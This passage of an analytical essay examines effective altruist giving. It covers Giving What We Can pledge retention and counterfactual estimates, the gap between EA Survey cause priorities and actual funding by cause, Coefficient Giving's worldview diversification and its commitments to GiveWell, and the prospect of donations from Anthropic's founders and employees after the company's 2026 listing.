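Pledgers who record any donations in a year give about $8,500 that year on average. Whitfield assumes that a pledger could give for 35 years, from about age 30 to retirement. Adding up the expected share of pledgers who record a donation in each of those years gives an average of only about 10.4 years of recorded donations per pledger, worth $88,000. The organisation adds 14 per cent for unrecorded donations to get its lifetime figure of roughly $100,000. Someone who gave $8,500 in each of the 35 years would give almost $300,000. The forecast is uncertain because the data behind the formula cover only about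 ten years, and a pledger who records even a tiny donation counts as having recorded one that year.

It is unclear how many pledgers give without recording it. Giving What We Can surveyed pledgers who had recorded nothing for 2023. Only about 10 per cent, or 48 people, replied, and 28 of them said they had donated. If the 48 were typical of the whole group, almost $25 million in donations went unrecorded that year. Whitfield thought this implausible and followed up with 50 people who had not replied. Six of them gave a figure for their donations to highly effective charities, and all six said zero. Two others said they had donated but gave no amount.

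If the six are typical, only about 5 per cent of pledgers with no recorded donations gave to highly effective charities. About 35 per cent of people who had pledged before 2023 did record a donation that year, so in total about 40 per cent of pledgers gave to such charities. (The evaluation goes on to say that 40 per cent may not be giving, which appears to be a slip for 60 per cent.)

With only six answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide enough that up to 46 per cent of the people who ignored the first survey could have donated, which would raise the overall share to about two-thirds. Whitfield thinks the truth is much closer to the lower figure, because people who had given would have been more willing to say so. Most of those who replied to the follow-up said that they intended to give in future or had no income in 2023, and those with no income had not broken a pledge to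 give a tenth of it.

The records can also overstate giving. Until recently, a pledger who entered a monthly donation and later cancelled it with the charity would still appear to be giving unless she also updated her record. Recurring entries made up about a fifth of the relevant pledge donations in 2023 and 2024. A preliminary check suggested that treating them more strictly could cut the estimate of recorded lifetime donations by 20 per cent or more, though some of the 14 per cent adjustment would then need to rise. Giving What We Can now counts these entries only if the pledger has confirmed them within the past 12 months.

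In the newest results, Whitfield (2026) reports in *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* that pledgers drop out faster than the previous evaluation estimated, but that those who stay give more over time. The lifetime figure hardly changes. People who try a temporary pledge before taking the 10% Pledge are much more likely to keep giving than the average pledger. They may have learned what they can afford, or the trial may have deterred people who would have dropped out later.

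New pledges to Giving What We Can have also recovered. There were around 1,200 a year in 2020–2022, about 600 in 2023 and about 900 in 2024. The number grew by another 24 per cent in 2025.

### How much of the giving the pledge causes

Someone who pledges a tenth of their income and gives it every year might have done so anyway. Giving What We Can asks donors what they would have given if they had never come across it, and assumes that people who don't answer were influenced less. Whitfield concluded that about a third of pledge donations in 2023 and 2024 happened because of the organisation. According to the evaluation, people are bad at imagining how their lives might have gone differently, so the figure is only a rough guide.

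Giving What We Can uses such estimates to calculate its giving multiplier, the amount it causes people to give to highly effective charities for each dollar it spends. Its best guess was 30 for 2020–2022 and 6 for 2023–2024. If every assumption is set pessimistically, the 2023–2024 figure falls to 0.9, which would mean that the organisation cost more than it raised. Whitfield considers that combination of assumptions very unlikely. The multiplier rose to 7 in 2025, when the organisation spent $2.3 million and estimated that it had caused $16 million in donations.

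Higher costs and fewer new pledges caused most of the fall from 30. In a discussion of the latest evaluation, Whitfield agreed that costs had grown faster than pledges since 2020–2022, but argued that a very high multiplier could mean the organisation was missing good chances to grow. That defence is reasonable if the extra spending brings in enough new giving, but the published multiplier is an average, so it can't show whether it does.

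### What a membership number means

The same records led to a dispute about how Giving What We Can describes its members. In 2025 its website described a giving community that included 9,840 lifetime members pledging at least a tenth of their income. A critic within the movement complained that many readers would think nearly all of them were giving a tenth. He had first raised the matter privately in April 2024, after finding that about a third of pledgers had never recorded a donation. He suggested that the website give only the number of people who had pledged.

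Giving What We Can replied that its wording was accurate because the number counted people who had made the pledge, and the pledge had never required them to record their donations. Some of its most engaged members record nothing. It also said it had no reliable estimate of how many people were keeping the pledge.

The reply answers the charge that the number is false, but the critic's wording would be clearer, because readers can easily mistake the number of people who have pledged for the number who give. If 40 per cent of the current 11,153 pledgers give to highly effective charities in a given year, that is about 4,500 people, and fewer still give the full ten per cent.

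### Compared with the general public

Effective altruists seem to give a larger share of their income than other people. Rethink Priorities reports that survey respondents gave a substantially greater share than the general US population. The apparent size of the difference depends on which average one uses.

Together, respondents gave 9.44 per cent of their combined income, far more than the median share of 2.96 per cent. The combined figure is the right one to compare with national giving as a share of national income, but much of it comes from the 26 or so largest donors. Everyone else's donations amount to only about 3.8 per cent of the same combined income.

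Dollar amounts raise the same problem. Rethink Priorities puts total charitable giving in the United States at $200 billion to $300 billion a year, or roughly $600 to $900 for each of about 330 million people, children included. The survey's mean of $7,516 is around ten times as much, while its median of $528 is slightly below that range. Rich donors raise the American average too, so it would be unfair to compare it with the survey's median.

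Only 30 per cent of the survey's respondents lived in the United States, and many were young. The analysts partly adjusted for this by comparing American respondents who were not students with people in a national survey, but that comparison still includes only the effective altruists who chose to answer.

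## Which causes receive the money, and which causes donors say matter most

Surveyed effective altruists would give almost equal shares of the movement's resources to people alive today and the long-run future, and most of the rest to animals. In practice, more than half of the money goes to causes that help people alive today, and only about a tenth goes to animals. But the people who answer surveys are mostly not the people who supply the money, so this difference is weak evidence that individual donors ignore their own priorities.

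### What members say matters most

In the 2024 EA Survey, about 1,850 members of the effective altruism movement rated each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority. They could give the top rating to more than one cause. Thirty-five per cent gave it to AI risk, 30 per cent to global health and poverty, 21 per cent to animal welfare and 15 per cent to biosecurity.

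The order changes if near-top ratings count as well. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan reports that about 70 per cent of respondents rated AI risk near the top or higher, with about the same share for global health and 62 per cent for biosecurity. Most respondents think biosecurity is important, but few put it first. They are more divided on animal welfare, which has more top ratings than biosecurity but which around 45 per cent placed below the near-top level. Opinion on climate change is also split, with 35 per cent rating it near the top or higher and 38 per cent saying it should get only some resources or none.

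Respondents can rate several causes highly without saying how they would divide a budget between them, so the 2024 survey also asked what share of the movement's resources should go to each of four broad groups. The average answers were 36.6 per cent for near-term causes that help humans, 35.0 per cent for longtermist causes, 24.3 per cent for near-term causes that help animals and 10.0 per cent for anything else. The longtermist group explicitly included global catastrophic risks, so even respondents who expect an AI disaster within ten years probably put AI there.

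These averages hide a lot of disagreement, since in every group some respondents wanted to give a cause everything and others nothing. *EA Survey* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) found a similar split over longtermism in the 2022 survey. Forty-six per cent agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, 37 per cent disagreed, and relatively few were in the middle. People who agreed tended to rate AI risk higher and global poverty lower, as did people comfortable with projects that will probably fail but would achieve a great deal if they worked.

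How involved people feel in the movement predicts their priorities better than age, gender or student status does:

| Preferred share of resources, 2024 | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term causes helping humans | 29.6% | 45.8% |
| Longtermist causes | 38.9% | 29.7% |

One reader of Elsey and Moss's analysis objected that the measure of engagement favours people who work in the movement over those who give money or have careers elsewhere, and that supporters of global health are more often in the second group. Moss agreed that engagement differs from commitment, but replied that the same tendency appears in other measures. For example, people who have taken the 10% Pledge favour longtermist causes more than other respondents do.

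In 2015 global health and poverty was well ahead of every other cause. Ratings for most causes then rose until about 2020, and since 2022 only AI risk and animal welfare have gained. Climate change and mental health had their lowest ratings so far in 2024. Some of the shift towards AI could come from a change in who answers, because the highly engaged rose from 44 per cent of respondents in 2019 to 55 per cent in 2022. But Elsey and Moss found that support for work on AI also rose among the less engaged.

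They also report a smaller survey from the winter of 2023–24, which about 600 people took, though not all of them answered every question. It used narrower categories, and the average preferred shares add up to exactly 100 per cent:

- global health and development, 29.7 per cent
- AI risk, 23.2 per cent
- farmed animals, 18.7 per cent
- other existential risks, 16.0 per cent
- wild animals, 5.1 per cent
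- everything else, 7.3 per cent

Animals receive 23.8 per cent here if the two animal categories are combined, slightly more than AI.

80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) reports that people at a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders would have given 28 per cent to AI, 9 per cent to global poverty and 8 per cent to animals. Staff of longtermist organisations were heavily represented there. Even so, ordinary members seem to want far more for animals and the global poor than these leaders did. This fits the complaint that leaders had become more interested in existential risk than the rest of the community.

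### Where the money goes

The best figures on individual members' gifts by cause are from the 2020 survey and cover donations made in 2019. Rethink Priorities counted the money that respondents said they had given to particular charities:

| Type of charity | Amount reported | Share of the four types |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | $1.70 million | 55% |
| Animals | $0.65 million | 21% |
| Long-term future and AI | $0.42 million | 14% |
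| Movement-building | $0.33 million | 11% |

Only 429 people named any category, and the four amounts cover about 29 per cent of the $10.7 million that respondents reported giving. A handful of donors gave most of that money, so the order of the causes could change depending on where a few large gifts went. Large gifts have less effect on the number of donors to each cause. Among the 429, 62 per cent had given to a poverty charity, 27 per cent to an animal charity and 18 per cent to a charity working on AI or the long-term future. The Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, had more donors than any other charity.

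Pledgers were more likely than other respondents to have given to each kind of charity. The difference was statistically significant for every kind except global health, which was popular with both groups.

In Giving What We Can's newer records, about 45 per cent of the pledge donations recorded in 2023 and 2024 went to global health and wellbeing. Whitfield and colleagues classified the largest recipients and a random sample of the smaller ones by hand. They left out some of the largest donors. Including a single $10 million gift to a climate fund would have dramatically changed the figures for people who had not pledged.

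*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) provides the most recent estimate for the movement as a whole. It counts money given to charities or programmes backed by an evaluator or grantmaker focused on impact. The total was about $2 billion in 2025, up from about $1.2 billion in 2024. Roughly $1 billion of the 2025 total came from Coefficient Giving, $490 million from GiveWell's other donors and $490 million from everyone else.

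| Share of money in 2025 | Whole ecosystem | Coefficient Giving | Everyone except Coefficient Giving and GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 50% | 35% | 40% |
| Global catastrophic risk | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Climate change | 5% | not listed | 20% |
| Other or unknown | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Global health received half of the total because all of GiveWell's money went there. The other two groups each gave it less than half of their money.

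The last group in the table includes many wealthy donors, so it does not represent ordinary members. Entrepreneurs who give through Founders Pledge account for about $180 million of its $490 million, and it also includes several funds for very rich donors. Part of its climate share comes from one anonymous donor, who gave about $50 million to Giving Green, a climate evaluator. Giving Green is spreading the grants over two years, so its 2025 total is about $30 million.

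Moore calls the breakdown rough. An AI model helped sort the money, and most of the shares look rounded to the nearest five or ten points. Some organisations did not report their figures, including two funders interested in AI, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. The first probably moves more than $10 million a year. Someone from Macroscopic, commenting on the previous year's memo, expected Macroscopic to give $30 million to $40 million in 2025. If the two funders gave $50 million in total, all to reduce catastrophic risk, that cause's share in the last group would rise from 20 to about 27 per cent.

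Comparisons with earlier years are also difficult. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025) puts 20 per cent of Coefficient Giving's 2024 money under global catastrophic risk and another 20 per cent under meta charities, which support other charities. The 2025 breakdown has no category for meta charities, so relabelling may explain some of the apparent jump in catastrophic risk from 20 to 50 per cent. It can't explain all of it, because the two categories together received about $260 million in 2024, and catastrophic risk alone received about $500 million in 2025.

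Rubens (2025) had similar difficulty tracking the trend. *Historical EA funding data* combined the grant records of several large funders, and Rubens at first thought that AI and other longtermist causes were displacing global health, but withdrew some of the post's conclusions after adding more data. Global health's share could well rise in 2026, since GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, partly with Coefficient Giving's money.

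### Measuring the gap

One way to compare these figures with the 2024 survey is to ask how much money would have to change causes for the actual split to match the preferred one. Take the difference between the actual and preferred share for each cause, add up the differences without their signs, and halve the total:

gap = ½ × Σ |actual share − preferred share|

The halving is needed because moving a dollar from global health to animals reduces two differences. A gap of zero means a perfect match. A gap of 100 means all the money goes to causes respondents would give nothing to.

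The two sources use different categories, so the calculation below includes climate change among near-term causes that help humans and equates global catastrophic risk with the survey's longtermist group. The survey's published shares add up to 105.9 per cent because each average covers only the people who answered for that group. The calculation therefore uses the 4.1 per cent left after the three main groups as the share for "Other".

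| Cause | Preferred | Whole ecosystem | Coefficient Giving | Everyone except Coefficient Giving and GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term, human (with climate) | 36.6% | 55% | 35% | 60% |
| Longtermist | 35.0% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Near-term, animal | 24.3% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Other | 4.1% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| **Gap in percentage points** | | **19** | **16** | **29** |

For the whole ecosystem, the sum is:

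(18.4 + 5.0 + 14.3 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 19.3

About 19 per cent of the money, or $380 million, would have to move. Nearly all of it would come from global health and climate. Roughly three-quarters would go to animals and the rest to longtermist causes.

Coefficient Giving's gap comes instead from giving 15 points more to longtermist causes and 14 points less to animals than respondents want. Its share for near-term human causes is almost exactly what they want. These figures give some support to critics who think the movement's largest funder spends too much on AI, since its longtermist share is above even the 38.9 per cent that highly engaged members prefer. They give just as much support to members who want much more spent on animals.

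The remaining donors' giving differs most from the allocation survey respondents would choose. These donors give 23 percentage points more to near-term human causes, and about 15 points less to longtermist causes and 14 less to animals.

This last result depends heavily on counting climate change as a near-term cause. That is reasonable, since Elsey and Moss found that people who support climate work tend to support other near-term causes too, but some donors give to climate charities because they fear a global catastrophe. If all climate money counted as longtermist, the gap for the remaining donors would fall from 29 points to 14, slightly below Coefficient Giving's 16. The gap for the whole ecosystem would also be 14, and almost all of it would be the shortfall for animals.

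Other choices change the gaps less. Scaling the survey's four published shares down to total 100 gives gaps of 20, 17 and 26 points. The 2023–24 survey, whose shares need no adjustment, gives 23, 16 and 33 if climate counts as "other". Using only the highly engaged respondents from 2024 gives 25, 17 and 35. In every version, the share of money going to animals is about 13 to 16 points below the share that stated priorities imply.

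Comparing the 2024 survey with money from the same year gives a gap of 32 points for the whole ecosystem if grants to meta charities count as "other", or 22 if they count as longtermist. The match may have improved since then, but it is hard to be sure with such rough categories.

### Whether the gap shows inconsistency

Suppose ten people answer the survey. Nine of them think AI matters most and give $500 each to AI safety charities. The tenth prefers malaria nets and gives $100,000 to buy them. Ninety per cent of respondents favour AI, but about 96 per cent of the money goes to nets, even though everyone gave to the cause they favour.

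Something like this is probably happening on a large scale. The survey gives each person equal weight, but larger donors count for more in the funding totals. 80,000 Hours notes that GiveWell brings in many donors who will fund only global health. GiveWell has tens of thousands of donors, so most of them cannot have been among the 1,850 people who took the survey. Among survey respondents, older people lean towards near-term causes and also give more, so total donations would lean towards those causes even if every respondent gave exactly according to their own ranking.

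Another problem is that the question is about how the movement should divide all its resources, including people's working time, rather than where respondents should make their own next donation. The answers can differ because the value of a further donation depends on how much others have already given. Someone might think that AI deserves a third of the movement's resources, but that AI safety charities already have enough money and another $1,000 would do more good in a vaccination programme.

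Small donors also tend to choose one or two charities, which can make their total giving differ from the split they prefer. If 100 people each wanted 40 per cent of the movement's resources to go to global health, 35 per cent to AI and 25 per cent to animals, but each made a single donation to their top cause, global health would receive everything. Real opinions are more varied, but Elsey and Moss estimate from the 2023–24 survey that about half of respondents would give global health their largest share, or tie it for the largest, and about 37 per cent would do so for AI. Global health could therefore easily receive more than its preferred 30 per cent if donors give only to their first choice.

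#### Filling the gaps that large funders leave

Defenders also suggest that smaller donors choose causes the large funders neglect. On this view, it is sensible for them to give a small share of their money to catastrophic risk because Coefficient Giving gives a large share of its own.

By a rough calculation, near-term human causes would have received about $725 million in 2025 if giving had matched the survey. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell's other donors alone gave them about $840 million. Before counting the remaining $490 million from other donors, animal causes were about $380 million short and longtermist causes about $190 million short. To bring the total closer to the survey, those other donors would have given nothing to global health or climate, most of their money to animals, and most of the rest to longtermist causes. They actually gave about 60 per cent to global health and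 climate and 10 per cent to animals.

As a group, then, these donors were not filling the gaps that the survey implies. Some individual donors may have been, and others may have looked for neglected charities within global health. American aid cuts threatened good health programmes in 2025, which gave donors a reason to support those programmes however much global health was receiving overall. But filling gaps does not explain the small share that went to animals. Coefficient Giving gave them only about 10 per cent of its money and GiveWell's donors gave them nothing, yet the remaining donors also gave them only about 10 per cent.

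#### Working on a cause instead of funding it

People who think AI matters most may be contributing through their careers. According to 80,000 Hours, global health received 44 per cent of the movement's money in 2019 but had 6 per cent of its most engaged people. AI received 10 per cent of the money and had 18 per cent of those people.

80,000 Hours combined the two by valuing each year of work at $100,000, a guess that it says could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The result can be set beside the preferences of the 2023–24 survey, although they come from different years:

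| Cause | Money only, 2019 | Money and labour, 2019 | Preferred, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 44% | 30% | 30% |
| AI and other catastrophic risks | 23% | 26% | 39% |
| Animals | 13% | 12% | 24% |
| Movement-building, cause prioritisation and rationality | 6% | 18% | not asked separately |

Counting labour as well as money removes the whole excess for global health. It closes much less of the shortfall for AI and other catastrophic risks, because many of the most engaged people were building the movement or studying how to set priorities. If much of that work was meant to bring more people into AI safety, as Gleiberman would argue, labour explains most of the longtermist shortfall too. Labour does not explain any of the gap for animals.

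Adding money and labour may also count the same resources twice, since grants pay many of these people's salaries. Labour would make less difference today unless the number of people has grown as fast as the money. Valuing each person's work at the same $100,000 a year and ignoring labour in other causes, raising the longtermist share from 30 to 35 per cent of the 2025 total would take about 1,500 full-time workers. That number is plausible for a field that has grown quickly, but the recent surveys do not include a count.

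#### Where the explanations run out

The shortfall for animals is the hardest part of the gap to explain away. Large funders have not filled it, and few of the most engaged people were working on animal causes in 2019. But ordinary members may not be responsible. In the 2020 survey, animal charities received 21 per cent of the money that respondents assigned to a cause, close to the 24 per cent that respondents wanted in 2024. If members still give about that share, the people who want more money for animals are already giving it, and the shortfall comes from richer donors with different priorities.

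The same data reflect less well on ordinary members when it comes to longtermist causes. Only 14 per cent of the assigned money went to charities working on AI or the long-term future, compared with the 35 per cent that respondents later preferred. Part of the gap could exist because opinions changed between 2019 and 2024, and part because some people work on AI instead of donating to it. Some longtermists may also give to charities with short-term benefits, a habit Max Daniel described. Survey averages cannot show how much each of these explanations contributes.

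Agreement between stated priorities and funding wouldn't prove much, because the funding may shape the priorities. In the discussion of Elsey and Moss's results, one commenter argued that longtermism's many supporters are unsurprising because most funding for building the movement favours it. Another mentioned the growing number of AI safety jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board. Moss accepted that funding and influence affect each other, but thought the influence of respected people's opinions in the movement was partly independent of funding. Coefficient Giving has the smallest gap of the three in the main calculation. It may be following members' views, leading them, or responding to the same arguments.

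### What linked records would settle

Most of the uncertainty comes from comparing one group's opinions with another group's donations. Collecting both from the same people would remove it. Much of the material already exists. Whitfield reports that Giving What We Can has sorted its recorded pledge donations by cause, and Rethink Priorities has shown that it can match one person's survey responses across years. With the donors' permission, the two organisations could link survey answers to donations.

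Besides asking how the movement should divide its resources, the survey should ask where the respondent thinks another $1,000 would do the most good, since that is the decision a donor faces. It should also ask what the respondent works on, and whether they chose a charity because large funders had neglected it. Donors should answer before they see a list of their own gifts, because people who have just been reminded that they gave to a malaria charity may make up a reason to justify the gift.

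The present data can't distinguish between two people who rank AI first and give everything to mosquito nets for different reasons. One works at an AI safety charity and thinks the field has more money than it can use well. The other is a dentist who thinks another $1,000 would do far more good if given to AI safety than if spent on nets, but has been giving to the net charity since university and never changed the standing order. Linked answers would show that only the first is following her principles.

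Records over several years would be even more useful. If people who come to favour animal welfare or AI safety usually redirect their donations within a year or two, the movement's claim to follow the evidence would look much stronger. If they change their survey answers but not their standing orders, critics would be right that these donors give out of habit. Researchers could also check whether gifts to a cause fall after a large grant to it becomes public, to measure how many donors respond to large funders.

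Even a good study would mainly describe people with ordinary incomes. Whitfield finds that several pledgers now give more than $1 million a year, and two or three such people could give more than thousands of others combined in any total by cause. The study should therefore report both the share of donors who follow their own ranking of causes and the share of dollars given that way.

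## How far a few large funders decide the total

The largest effective altruist donor by dollars is a married couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving supplied about $1 billion of the roughly $2 billion that the movement gave in 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), more than $200 million of its money came from donors other than Good Ventures. That leaves about $800 million from the couple, or 40 per cent of the movement's total. The roughly 20,000 people who record donations with Giving What We Can gave about a tenth as much.

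Dollars matter more than the number of donors in judging what the movement's money does, and a change of mind by one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz, can outweigh anything that ordinary members do. But they are only two people among many thousands, so each donor should count once in judging whether effective altruists live up to their principles. Critics go wrong when they use grant totals to describe typical members, as do defenders who excuse those totals by pointing to typical members.

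Coefficient Giving also influences money it doesn't give. It funds fundraisers and careers organisations that together moved about $300 million in 2025, and it has nearly tripled the budget for that work in 2026. The donors made their own choices, but Coefficient helped decide which advisers they came across.

### How the money became concentrated

Tuna and Moskovitz founded Good Ventures in 2011, and InfluenceWatch, a site that tracks nonprofits and their funders, traces nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money to them. Open Philanthropy gave about $650 million in 2024 and more in 2025 than in any previous year. Its budget for technical AI safety research grew even faster, from $46 million to $157 million across more than 200 grants, after one team published a detailed call for proposals and simplified its approval process. Many AI safety charities had a much better year because of decisions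 by a handful of grantmakers.

Jaan Tallinn has been the steadiest of the other large AI safety donors. He gives mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. For each year from 2020 to 2024, he promised grants worth at least 20,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether, valued at its lowest price that year. In 2024 that minimum was about $42 million, and he gave about $51 million. This is a fairly cautious way to promise volatile wealth, because the minimum falls when the price of ether does.

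Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, named after his cryptocurrency exchange, announced in February 2022 that it hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million. In November the exchange went bankrupt, and the fund's staff resigned and warned grantees that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. The charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism later agreed to return to the bankruptcy estate about $27 million it had already received.

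FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. According to Fortune (2025), the stake sold for $884 million in 2024, and the proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The figures only partly support this. Coefficient more than doubled the money it directed for outside donors in 2025, but Good Ventures still supplied about four-fifths of its total.

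### Separate budgets for rival outlooks

Coefficient divides its money between causes such as malaria nets, hen welfare and AI using worldview diversification, an approach that Holden Karnofsky set out in 2016. A worldview here is a set of moral and empirical beliefs that makes some causes look much better than others. Coefficient gives each worldview it finds plausible a separate budget, and its staff look for the best grants by that worldview's standards.

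An example shows why a funder might want this. Suppose that on a near-term worldview a dollar spent on nets does 1 unit of good and a dollar spent on AI safety does 0.1. On a longtermist worldview nets still do 1 unit, but AI safety does 1,000, because so many future people would benefit. A funder who gives the longtermist worldview only a 10 per cent chance of being right would estimate the value of a dollar for AI safety as

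0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1,000 ≈ 100 units, against 1 for nets.

A funder that simply maximised expected value would give all its money to AI safety, at least until the returns there had fallen a hundredfold. It would ignore the near-term worldview, even though it thinks that worldview is 90 per cent likely to be right. With separate budgets, it might instead give $60 million to the near-term worldview and $40 million to the longtermist one.

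One argument for separate budgets is that the calculation assumes good can be measured in the same units on both worldviews, and nobody has an agreed way to do that. Another is that a very large funder meets diminishing returns in any single cause. The main objection is that the method doesn't set the size of each budget. Someone has to choose, and $20 million would be as consistent with the method as $60 million. Coefficient is so large that moving $200 million from one budget to another in 2025 would have shifted the whole movement's split by 10 percentage points.

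Within a budget, Coefficient tries to equalise marginal returns by moving money between programmes until the last dollar does about the same good in each. It sometimes does this across causes too. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, wrote in his 2025 letter that it still faces some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". Berger thinks that supporting GiveWell adds some worldview diversification, because GiveWell's grants are safer and rest on more evidence than Coefficient's bets on policy and research. Otis Reid, another Coefficient leader, thinks the ordinary comparison of returns already covers this.

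### What Coefficient's decisions did to GiveWell

GiveWell's history with its largest supporter shows how far one funder's plans can move a total:

| Decision | Commitment to GiveWell's recommendations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $300 million for 2023–2025 | $100 million |
| December 2025 | $175 million for 2026 | $175 million |
| July 2026 | Raised to $1 billion for 2026 | $1 billion |
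| Later in 2026 | Another $3.5 billion for 2027–2028 | $1.75 billion |

The $300 million was a cut that returned support to roughly its 2020 level after larger gifts in 2021 and 2022. GiveWell warned at the time that it would need strong growth in other donations to make up the difference. If Coefficient had made the July 2026 increase of $825 million in 2025 instead, and no other donor had changed their giving, global health's share of the movement's money would have been about 65 per cent rather than 50.

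Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that Coefficient raised the amount because it expected much more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and from others. A dollar achieves more before many donors are competing for the same good projects, and charities need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums. GiveWell was already growing, from 38 researchers to 79 in two years.

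Coefficient halved its funding bar for global health and wellbeing from about 2,000x to about 1,000x, its level in 2022–23. At 1,000x, a dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A health programme meets that bar if it saves a year of healthy life for every $100. Coefficient estimates that its bar is roughly 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, where the threshold is 6. GiveWell's weakest acceptable grant therefore does about a third more good per dollar than Coefficient's, so shifting money to GiveWell should do more good until the two bars are equal.

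Beliefs about AI also affected the decision. Coefficient and Good Ventures generally expect that transformative AI, if the world handles it safely, could make everyone much richer and reduce the need for global health donations. The sooner they expect this, the faster they want to spend a fixed sum on global health. A donor who disagrees about AI could reasonably spread the same money over more years. Good Ventures had also long preferred to spend faster, and Coefficient deferred to that preference more than it had before.

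In July Coefficient called the $1 billion "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state", but its commitment for the next two years is larger. Coefficient didn't break a promise, because it had warned that its future spending was very hard to predict. Even so, a charity that planned for a fall in 2027 would have planned badly.

The uncertainty is easy to see in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), which treats the expected new money as the product of three uncertain values: how much some very volatile assets are worth, what share of them will soon go to philanthropy, and what share of that philanthropy will go to global health and wellbeing. Suppose the assets are worth $200 billion, donors soon give away 10 per cent, and a quarter of that goes to global health:

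$200 billion × 0.10 × 0.25 = $5 billion.

If each value is half as large, the result is $625 million, an eighth as much. Coefficient thinks the new money is as likely to be much larger than it expects as to be low or zero.

Coefficient Giving and GiveWell funded a $276 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient contributed $212 million, part of it from its $1 billion 2026 commitment, and GiveWell contributed $64 million. Coefficient describes the grant as its largest ever.

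### New money from AI companies

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could create donors much larger than Good Ventures. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company sold shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and at $87.64 on the third.

The seven co-founders hold about 240 million shares each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Their promise to give away 80 per cent is therefore a promise of about 1.34 billion shares:

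7 × 240 million × 0.80 × $83 ≈ $112 billion.

Each dollar the share price rises or falls changes the value of the promise by about $1.3 billion, more than the couple behind Good Ventures gave in 2025. In October, at the last private price, the promise was worth a little under $80 billion.

If the founders gave away their shares, they would lose most of their wealth but little of their power. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders control holds a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most stockholder matters and no claim on profits. A separate trust elects most of the board.

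About half of Anthropic's employees also take part in a donation scheme. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer employees. An early employee who pledges 1,000 shares directs 4,000, worth $332,000 at the listing price. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that, at $95 a share, employees have pledged about $23 billion and the company's match would add $53 billion. If three-to-one and one-to-one are the only match rates, about two-thirds of the pledged shares are matched at the higher rate, so longer-serving employees will direct most of this money.

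Most of these shares cannot be sold yet. Employees may not sell during a lock-up period of up to 180 days, which should end by mid-May 2027 and could end sooner. The founders' lock-up lasts up to a year, although they may be able to release some shares after about 180 days.

#### Promised, transferred and granted

Press reports often add together money that donors have promised, money they have transferred to an independent charity, and money that has been granted to working organisations. Donors can still change their minds about money they have only promised. They can't take back money they have transferred, but the charity may hold it for years before a working organisation receives a grant it can spend.

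| Source | Promised | Transferred | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their shares, about $112 billion at $83 a share | No reported total | No reported total |
| Anthropic's employees, with the match | About $76 billion at $95 a share | No reported total, and most shares remain locked up | No reported total |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares, and possibly more later | 847 million shares, but only to a company that Anthropic owns | None reported |
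| Coefficient Giving, through GiveWell | $4.5 billion for 2026–2028 | Not reported separately | Part of the $212 million for nets, among other grants |

In the table's terms, the money in the third row's fund is still closer to a promise than a transfer, although Anthropic announced the fund in October and has put in shares worth about $74 billion at $87.64 each. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), a close reading of Anthropic's announcement and its stock market filing, points out that the fund is a wholly owned subsidiary and that Anthropic's board decides what the fund pays out until the board approves another arrangement. American law requires a nonprofit foundation to distribute part of its wealth every year and disclose its tax returns. With Anthropic's structure, Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University told AFP, "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary".

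The board may add another 2 per cent of the company each time the share price rises by half, starting from $83. For the first addition, the price would have to be above $124.50 on at least 90 of 120 trading days. Anthropic says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

Employees' gifts could also stall before reaching other charities, because many will probably go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants later. American law requires no annual payout from these accounts, so an employee could put in $10 million, take the tax deduction at once and recommend no grants for a decade. Adam Nash expects this younger generation to give quickly, but his forecast deserves somewhat less weight because he runs a company that provides such accounts to Anthropic's staff. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, also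 expects urgency from AI donors, but he told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

The new donors would make the movement less dependent on Tuna and Moskovitz, but perhaps not much safer. Anthropic's founders, employees and early investors all hold the same stock, so if it fell by half, their gifts would shrink together. The OpenAI Foundation's main asset, a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI, is in the same industry. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values that stake at about $130 billion. The movement learned from FTX that relying on one donor is dangerous, but reliance on one kind of asset is harder to notice when there are many donors.

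### Donors with stakes in the companies that charities study

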